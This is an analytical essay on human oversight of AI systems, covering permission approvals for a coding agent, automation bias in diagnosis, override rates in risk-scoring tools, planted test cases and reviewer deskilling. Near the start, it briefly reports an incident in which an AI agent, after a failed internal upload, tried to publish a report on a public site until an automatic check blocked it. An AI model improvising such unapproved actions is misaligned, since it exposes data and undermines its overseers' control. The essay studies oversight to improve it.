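Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and it covers things they have opinions about. A request to run one command comes in the middle of other work, and the user may need to reconstruct what the agent is doing to judge whether the command is safe.

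The contrast suggests that people engage with plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they notice dangers in them. Users may turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something they forgot to mention. Testing whether they notice dangers would require planting errors in plans.

Reviewers also can't tell from a plan what the agent will improvise. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check stopped it. No plan would have included that step, so approving plans works best alongside checks on individual actions.

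The insurer could divide the work in a similar way. An experienced handler would approve the instructions the AI uses to recognise a slow leak, including which date to take from an invoice, and software would flag every invoice with two dates. Someone who reads "use the earliest date on the invoice" once, with time to think, has a fair chance of seeing the problem, and a better chance than they would have when reading their fortieth refusal of the day.

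### Doctors with wrong advice

Wrong AI advice also affects physicians, who have more reason to think about a diagnosis than the testers had when clicking through requests on someone else's project. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

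Physicians who received sound AI recommendations in all six cases scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

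Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI. Physicians given flawed advice did worse than colleagues given good advice, but the trial can't show whether they did worse than they would have without AI.

In an earlier experiment, from 2023, the errors came after a good start. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

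| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions are a very short track record, and the insurer's reviewers see more than that in a morning. But every radiologist in the experiment saw the same run of correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that run from the effect of wrong advice in general. The 30% error rate was also far above that of any system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

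Experience gave the radiologists in the mammography study some protection against AI errors, and it gave more in a study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked at 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers correctly saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63% either way. Each group contributed just 30 readings, so the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

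An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This kind of error is more worrying for the insurer, because a reviewer who has learned that the system highlights suspicious invoices may stop looking at the ones it doesn't highlight.

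Agreement with a wrong answer isn't always automation bias, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' mistakes with and without sight of an AI's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and the AI produced suggestions in every one but showed them only in some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but it is the right measure of automation bias, and counting all 55.8% would greatly overstate the problem. The AI also raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from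 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for the company that makes the tool.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who hadn't. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which counts against the idea that the doctors were copying the chatbot's assessment. But the comparison did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong.

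### Whether people improve on the AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI.

Many of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but later results with language models fit the pattern. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

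In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, but with a customised version of GPT-4. It set the clinician's diagnoses beside its own, showed where they agreed and disagreed, and critiqued both. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score. Everett and colleagues credit the gain to the design of the collaboration, though their participants also had more practice with AI than those in the earlier trial.

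An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, concludes that AI working alone may soon give better care in parts of medicine than doctors with AI. That follows if only the average score matters. But oversight also has to deal with rare mistakes that do great damage, and a reviewer who prevents one of those a year can be worth having even if the average falls slightly.

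### What a low override rate can mean

Public bodies rarely publish how often their reviewers catch AI errors, but some have disclosed how often staff depart from a computer's assessment. Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Police choose protective measures based on the score, which they may raise manually. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

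Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending, which informs decisions on parole and prison leave. About a hundred staff members, called validators, confirm or change the risk level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decisions matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

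Override rates of 5% look like rubber-stamping. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organisation that examines algorithms, concludes from the 95% figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure alone can't support that conclusion. With p as the AI's error rate, d as the detection rate and f as the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn, the override rate is

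pd + (1 − p)f.

Very different combinations of the three can produce the same override rate. The table shows three possible months at the insurer, each with 10,000 reviewed claims and 500 overrides.

| AI errors | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 200 | 10 | 490 | 680 |

In the first month, the reviewers make no mistakes. In the second, the system is bad, and they miss three quarters of its errors. In the third, they override the decisions on one claim in twenty at random, and the insurer would have done better without them. The insurer has to find out which decisions were right to tell these months apart.

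Outcomes are also hard to interpret. According to The Star, 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women by partners or former partners, 55 of the victims had one of those two ratings. A low score does not guarantee safety, but these figures don't show how many of the scores an attentive officer could have corrected with what was known at the time. If most women in the system receive one of the two lowest ratings, many of those killed will have had a low rating even when the score is informative.

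A similar difficulty arises with RisCanvi. A 2014 report found that it had rated 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. AlgorithmWatch adds that more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The validators might still have had good reasons to agree with the risk category, because an inmate with a one-in-five chance of reoffending may belong in a higher category than one with a one-in-fifty chance, even though neither is likely to reoffend. They also work from the same interviews that produce the score, so some agreement is to be expected.

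An agency that pressed its staff to override AI recommendations more often could easily end up with worse decisions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a compilation of 48 comparisons between statistical prediction and professional judgment. Statistical prediction did better in 52% of them, professionals did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

People also do not always agree with AI more over time. Judges in Virginia at first changed their sentences in response to a risk score but later relied on it less, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

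Even a justified override may have little effect. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites press reports of cases in which Catalan prison staff lowered an inmate's risk level and gave their reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original, higher score in parole proceedings to oppose release. Those cases would still count as successful human intervention in an override rate.

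### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws and policies require a human overseer because of worries about automated decisions. In 2022, the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed such policies for government algorithms and argued that they make matters worse. In his view, people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them, but the expectation that they will catch mistakes makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools that are flawed or that nobody should use for the purpose at all. The overseer then gets blamed when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then have a say in whether to go ahead.

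European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The restriction does not cover RisCanvi because prison staff formally make the decisions, even if the validators rarely change anything. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the law has a big hole for such cases. Judges regard the administration as the decision-maker, so an inmate would find it very difficult to challenge the score.

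Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but notes that researchers still dispute how strong the evidence of bias is. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups, and other bodies could hold them to account. This responds to the first half of Green's argument, but an agency could still cite an elaborate oversight structure as a reason to adopt a bad tool.

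A second reply is that without the tool, officials would usually decide alone, and they make mistakes too. Carlos Castillo, who has studied RisCanvi for years with the Catalan government's research centre, writes for the research foundation ICREA that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If that is right, abolishing it could keep more people in prison. Singh and Castillo also cite evidence that assessments of reoffending are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured tool and can overrule it, which is roughly the arrangement Green doubts. A tool that matches the experts can still have serious faults, though. The same paper reports that a 2024 outside audit found a high rate of missed reoffenders and more false alarms for some nationalities than others.

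The replies are strongest against the claim that human oversight is useless. The criticism that oversight legitimises bad tools still holds wherever a rule requires only that a person be present. Laux found that the draft of the EU's AI Act required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. If a rule required a measured detection rate, it would be much harder to comply just by signing off on decisions.

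### Changing how people review

If anchoring is part of the problem, it might help to have reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians either to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own first. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

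Judging first did not help in that trial, but the trial didn't test how well clinicians catch AI errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI did better than the clinicians, so anchoring on its answers often helped. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians who had judged first raised their score on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. An experiment that planted errors and varied whether clinicians judged before or after seeing the AI's answer would be more useful to an insurer.

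In the same trial, the clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. This biased the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, towards their own diagnoses. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to hide each from the other until both are complete.

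Suppose the insurer does this for its 1,500 selected claims, of which 100 have wrong recommendations. If a reviewer working alone gets 5% of claims wrong, and those mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two will disagree on 165 claims. The AI will be wrong in 95 of them and the reviewer in 70. Someone then has to look closely at 165 files, which is manageable. On all 10,000 claims there would be 680 disagreements, and the AI would be right in 490 of them. Judging first therefore makes most sense after a good sorting rule has picked out the risky claims. It also takes the full fifteen minutes every time, because the reviewer can't see the AI's answer first.

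A second human reviewer helps more when the two people miss different errors. Two of Anthropic's testers, each with a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, would together catch about 25% if their misses were unrelated. They would probably catch less if the second tester saw the first one's approval, since physicians follow wrong advice from a human expert as readily as from an AI.

The second review also has fewer errors left to find. If each reviewer catches 75% of errors, the first misses 25%, and the second catches three quarters of those, or about 19% of the original errors. If a review costs €10 and an error loses €400, the second review saves more than it costs only when the claim's original chance of error is above 13%. For the €1,800 kitchen floor, the threshold is 3%.

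Smaller batches address fatigue. If the detection rate in Anthropic's study fell from 17% to 5% because testers got tired, ending sessions earlier would keep it near 17%. Testers would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions can't fix a review process that starts out this weak. The study also didn't test whether a break restores attention.

Sending reviewers fewer, riskier cases may help more, because they would see errors more often. In the insurer's riskiest 500 claims, 60 recommendations are wrong, so a reviewer would find an error in about one file in eight instead of one in fifty. Signals that mark individual answers as doubtful could work in a similar way. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each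 case raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

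## Testing reviewers and keeping their skill

Shorter sessions, riskier files and traffic-light signals may all help reviewers, but the insurer can't tell unless it knows how many errors reviewers miss. Its ordinary records won't show this, so it has to test reviewers with errors it already knows about.

### Planting errors with known answers

A planted test case has a known error and is mixed in with real cases to measure how often reviewers catch such errors. Anthropic's vendor planted a single command per tester, but an employer can plant cases every month and track the detection rate over time.

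The best test cases are based on errors the AI has actually made. The insurer takes an old claim for which an adjuster has established the right answer, changes the names and dates, and attaches the AI's wrong recommendation. The case then joins the ordinary queue with the usual attachments. A reviewer who rings the plumber would discover the test, so the file itself should contain enough information to reveal the error.

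The claims software keeps a hidden list of the test cases and blocks any payment or letter that the reviewer's decision would trigger. After the reviewer decides, the software reveals the test and shows the error. Someone should read the reviewer's stated reason before recording the error as caught, because a reviewer can reject the recommendation on unrelated grounds without finding the error.

Suppose the insurer plants 50 cases in a month and its reviewers catch 40. The measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough for deciding which claims to review, since the threshold for an average claim only moves between 2.8% and 3.7% across that range. It is less satisfactory for estimating losses, because reviewers could be missing from 11 to 33 of the 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,500 selected claims, at a cost of €4,400 to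 €13,200 a month. The insurer also needs the detection rate to adjust its count of the AI's errors for the ones nobody caught.

The result depends on which errors the insurer plants. If 25 of the planted errors are easy to catch and 25 are hard, reviewers might catch 24 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, again 40 in total. But if four fifths of the AI's real errors are hard to catch, the detection rate on real errors is only about 70%.

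Fifty cases are also too few to measure any one reviewer accurately. Divided among three reviewers, they come to about 17 each, and a reviewer who catches 14 of 17 could have a true catch rate anywhere between 59% and 94%. Planted errors don't show how often reviewers wrongly override a recommendation, so the insurer has to measure that separately, by planting old claims with correct recommendations or by having an adjuster check a sample of real overrides.

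The 50 reviews cost €500 a month, plus the time someone spends preparing the cases.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports have tested their security officers with fake threats for 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was adding a system called threat image projection to its baggage scanners. The system inserts pictures of guns and other dangerous items into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them.

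Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. When an officer presses the button to report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it, in case there is also something real inside.

The fictional items are also meant to give officers something to find, because almost no passenger carries a bomb and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Fifty planted cases would have a milder effect at the insurer, raising the share of wrong recommendations in the review queue from 6.7% to 9.7%.

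Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. For most of the period, about 100 tests per officer were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between officers rather than luck. Buser and colleagues consider 70% adequate for comparing groups, but recommend at least 80% for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took roughly 160 to 210 tests per officer. At 17 tests a month, an insurer would need about a year to judge one reviewer by that standard.

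Officers who scored well on the fictional items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. On average, officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. The scores therefore help to rank officers and track changes in performance, but an officer who catches 90% of the projected guns will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

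### When staff recognise the tests

Some of the projected items look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 test images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The officers considered 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the item seemed to pass through another object or because no terrorist would put it where it was, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had projected the item onto loose things in a tray, but only 8% when the image showed a bag or suitcase.

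Officers who recognise fakes get scores that overstate their ability. They may also start looking for signs of a fake instead of a weapon. Projecting all the fakes into suitcases would make the images more realistic, but officers might then stop paying attention to trays, so Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend keeping some tests there.

Remembering the test images can inflate reviewers' scores, even when the images are good. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. We can't tell from the data whether the officers became more skilled or came to recognize the images.

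The insurer could tell them apart by comparing results on old and new test cases. If reviewers catch 95% of the errors in cases it has used before and 75% in cases it has just written, 75% is the better estimate of how many real errors they catch. The insurer should also vary the type of error, because reviewers who learn that every test involves an invoice with two dates will check the dates and may not read the rest.

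Occasional covert tests are also useful. An employee could submit a false claim through the website, so that it passes through the AI and the sorting rule like any other claim. Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep their covert tests because officers may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fictional item.

How the employer uses the scores matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. At the insurer, a bonus for catching planted cases would give colleagues a reason to warn each other about them.

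### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Planted cases measure how well people review today. Organisations also need to know whether people who have worked with an AI for months can still do the job without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find more of them prevent more cancers.

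*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths. From then on, the AI was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

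The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

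Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The highest initial rate at any centre, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, and an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If AI normally improves detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues raise a different possibility, that randomised trials overstate how much AI helps. These trials often compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones by doctors who also use AI, and exposure to it may make those doctors worse on their own.

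Even if the decline is real, it may not be a loss overall. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention from scanning each frame to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this shift dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

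### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

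| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, an insurer that keeps its AI could still see its reviewers lose skill.

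*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors tend to get better over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

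AI may help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, though they studied only six doctors. Sánchez reviewed the wider literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

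### Immediate, habituation and skilling effects

These studies are hard to interpret partly because they compare the same doctors at different times. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose comparing people at the same time who have had different amounts of exposure to the AI. Suppose a large insurer does this after six months, with these results on difficult claims:

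| Last six months | Today | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 95% |
| Without AI | With AI | 98% |
| With AI | With AI | 96% |
| With AI | Without AI | 91% |

The immediate effect is how much the AI changes the performance of someone who has never used it before, here 98 − 95 = +3 points. The habituation effect is how much six months of use changes performance with the AI, here 96 − 98 = −2. The skilling effect is how much the same six months change performance without it, here 91 − 95 = −4. A negative skilling effect means that people have lost skill, and a positive one means that they have learned from using the AI.

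The global effect compares always having the AI with never having it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 3 − 2 = +1. An insurer that measured only this would conclude that the AI helps and keep using it. It wouldn't notice that two thirds of the initial benefit had gone, or that its staff would get 9% of these claims wrong on a day when the system was down.

A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect suggests that people need practice with the AI before they use it on real cases. A negative habituation effect is harder to interpret, because people may have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Planted cases would also help, since reviewers who accept everything catch fewer planted errors, while those who ignore good advice wrongly override it more often.

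To estimate all of the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge trial, which randomly assigns people to four groups. One group has the AI throughout, one never has it, one starts without it and receives it at staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. In any month, researchers can estimate the immediate effect by comparing people who have just received the AI with people who have never had it. They can estimate the habituation effect by comparing long-term users with new recipients, and the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the AI with those who never had it. Because each comparison is made within the same month, a change in the patients or claims affects everyone being compared.

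Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the same person gets AI help. The unaided decisions then come from people the AI has already influenced, a weakness Budzyń and colleagues suspected in the colonoscopy trials. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how repeated use changes people's behaviour.

With six monthly periods, the staggered trial has twelve different schedules, so it needs at least twelve reviewers, and many more for precise results. The imaginary insurer needs only two or three full-time reviewers for its selected claims. The method also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that participants don't influence one another. Those conditions are hard to meet in an office where the supplier updates the software and colleagues talk to one another.

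### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, believe the danger is already clear enough to act on. They argue that current AI agents make human oversight worse, and summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts with review, where the person who wants the agent to finish a task also has to police it. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgments, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.

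Over time, the agent also takes over the work that taught people to judge such decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the irony that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failures.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever output is confident and easy to skim, training may make the output more confident and easier to skim, which would weaken review further.

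The best reply to concerns about lost skill is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents are different because users have to authorise actions rather than evaluate search results. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But neither the reports nor the study shows that people catch fewer errors than before, and the Norwegian and Japanese doctors did not clearly lose skill.

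The argument is much stronger about the moment of review. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which can happen even when reviewers have lost no skill. Mitchell and colleagues are also right that better software can't give a reviewer expertise or free time, so some of the remedies have to come from the employer.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

The most common proposal is to have reviewers regularly work without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule this work and to measure performance with and without AI separately.

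Unaided work is a sensible way to keep people in practice, but the Polish study gives a reason for caution. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If the AI caused the fall in detection, that unaided work didn't prevent it. Perhaps unaided work keeps people in practice only if they find out what they missed, which doctors don't in an ordinary colonoscopy.

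An insurer can provide that feedback by having reviewers practise on old claims with established answers, so that their mistakes don't affect customers. One day of practice a month for three reviewers takes 24 hours and costs €960 a month. Their scores would show whether their unaided skill is falling, though the insurer would need months of results to distinguish a small decline from luck.

Rotating reviewers can protect their attention and their skill. To protect attention, EU rules let airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. Protecting skill requires longer rotations, in which a reviewer might spend several weeks handling new claims from start to finish. The drawback is that whoever takes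 over the reviewing will know less about the AI's recurring mistakes.

None of this will last if managers judge reviewers by the number of files they close. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, observes that productivity targets leave little room for slower, more reflective work, and that a competitor selling the same AI without the interruptions has an advantage. The insurer would have to schedule practice hours and lower the targets to match.

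De Jong also warns against relying on prompts that ask people to stop and think. Researchers have mostly tested these prompts in single sessions, and their effect may wear off as people learn to click through them. People may also start to reflect only when the software tells them to.

Training reviewers on their past mistakes is the easiest remedy to combine with planted cases. EU rules already require extra training for airport officers whose scores are too low. The insurer's reviewers could spend an hour a month on the errors they missed, including real ones found in the random sample of finished claims. To check whether this works, the insurer should test them afterwards on new cases, because an error they discussed last week is easy to spot. If a reviewer still misses errors in foreign medical bills after several rounds of training, the insurer should send those bills to someone else.

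## Where doubtful cases go and who may decide

Sending foreign medical bills to someone else helps only if that person has the time to read them and the authority to decide. The insurer should arrange both before the first bill arrives. It also has to decide who or what can refer a case, which documents go with it, when an answer is due, and what happens if none comes.

### One roof claim, three levels

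A customer of the imaginary insurer reports that a storm tore tiles off their roof, and uploads photographs and a roofer's quote for €6,400. The AI recommends refusal because one photograph shows rotten wood and the policy excludes damage from poor maintenance. The sorting rule sends the claim to a reviewer, as it does every recommended refusal above €1,000.

The reviewer notices that the rot is in one corner, while most of the missing tiles came from the other side of the roof. The photographs don't show what caused the damage, and the claim is above the reviewer's €5,000 limit, so the reviewer escalates it to a senior adjuster. The adjuster phones the roofer and concludes that the storm blew off most of the tiles, but that the rotten corner, which accounts for €1,500 of the quote, would have held if the wood had been sound.

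The adjuster also finds that the customer bought the house in August and that the surveyor's report did not mention rot. This raises a question about the policy, namely whether the exclusion covers a fault the customer could not have known about. The answer will affect other claims, so the adjuster passes the question to the claims director, who consults the insurer's lawyer, decides that the exclusion does not apply, and pays the full amount.

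| | Reviewer | Senior adjuster | Claims director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the documents support the refusal? | Did the storm or the rot bring the tiles down? | Does the exclusion cover a hidden fault? |
| Powers | Pay or refuse up to €5,000; ask for documents | Pay or refuse up to €25,000; send a surveyor; order emergency work | Decide any claim; settle how the insurer reads the policy; stop the AI from recommending refusals on a given ground |
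| Answer due | Four working hours | Same day if the damage is getting worse, otherwise two days | Two working days |
| If no answer comes | Another reviewer takes the claim | Emergency work goes ahead and the duty adjuster takes the claim | The refusal stays on hold and a deputy decides |

The director's last power matters most for later customers. If the director could only pay this claim, the AI would still recommend refusing the next claim from someone who had just bought a house with hidden rot.

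In the note to the adjuster, the reviewer should ask a question the adjuster can answer, such as what brought down the tiles on the far side. If the reviewer just writes "please check", the adjuster has to start again from the first photograph. The reviewer should also mention that rain is forecast for Saturday. It is better for reviewers to put their own opinion at the end, because the adjuster may anchor on it as reviewers do on the AI's answer.

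The recipient also needs to be able to change a proposed action, not just approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. With user confirmation, a person approves the proposed action. With return of control, the person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. An adjuster who could only confirm would have to refuse the roof claim or pay all €6,400. With return of control, the adjuster could pay €4,900 on Friday and leave the corner for the director.

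Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. An adjuster whose bonus depends on keeping payments low should therefore not make the final decision on refusals.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the reviewer's request is still open on Friday evening, after the adjuster has gone home. The insurer's software could let the AI's refusal take effect, hold the claim, or restore the arrangement that existed before the AI acted.

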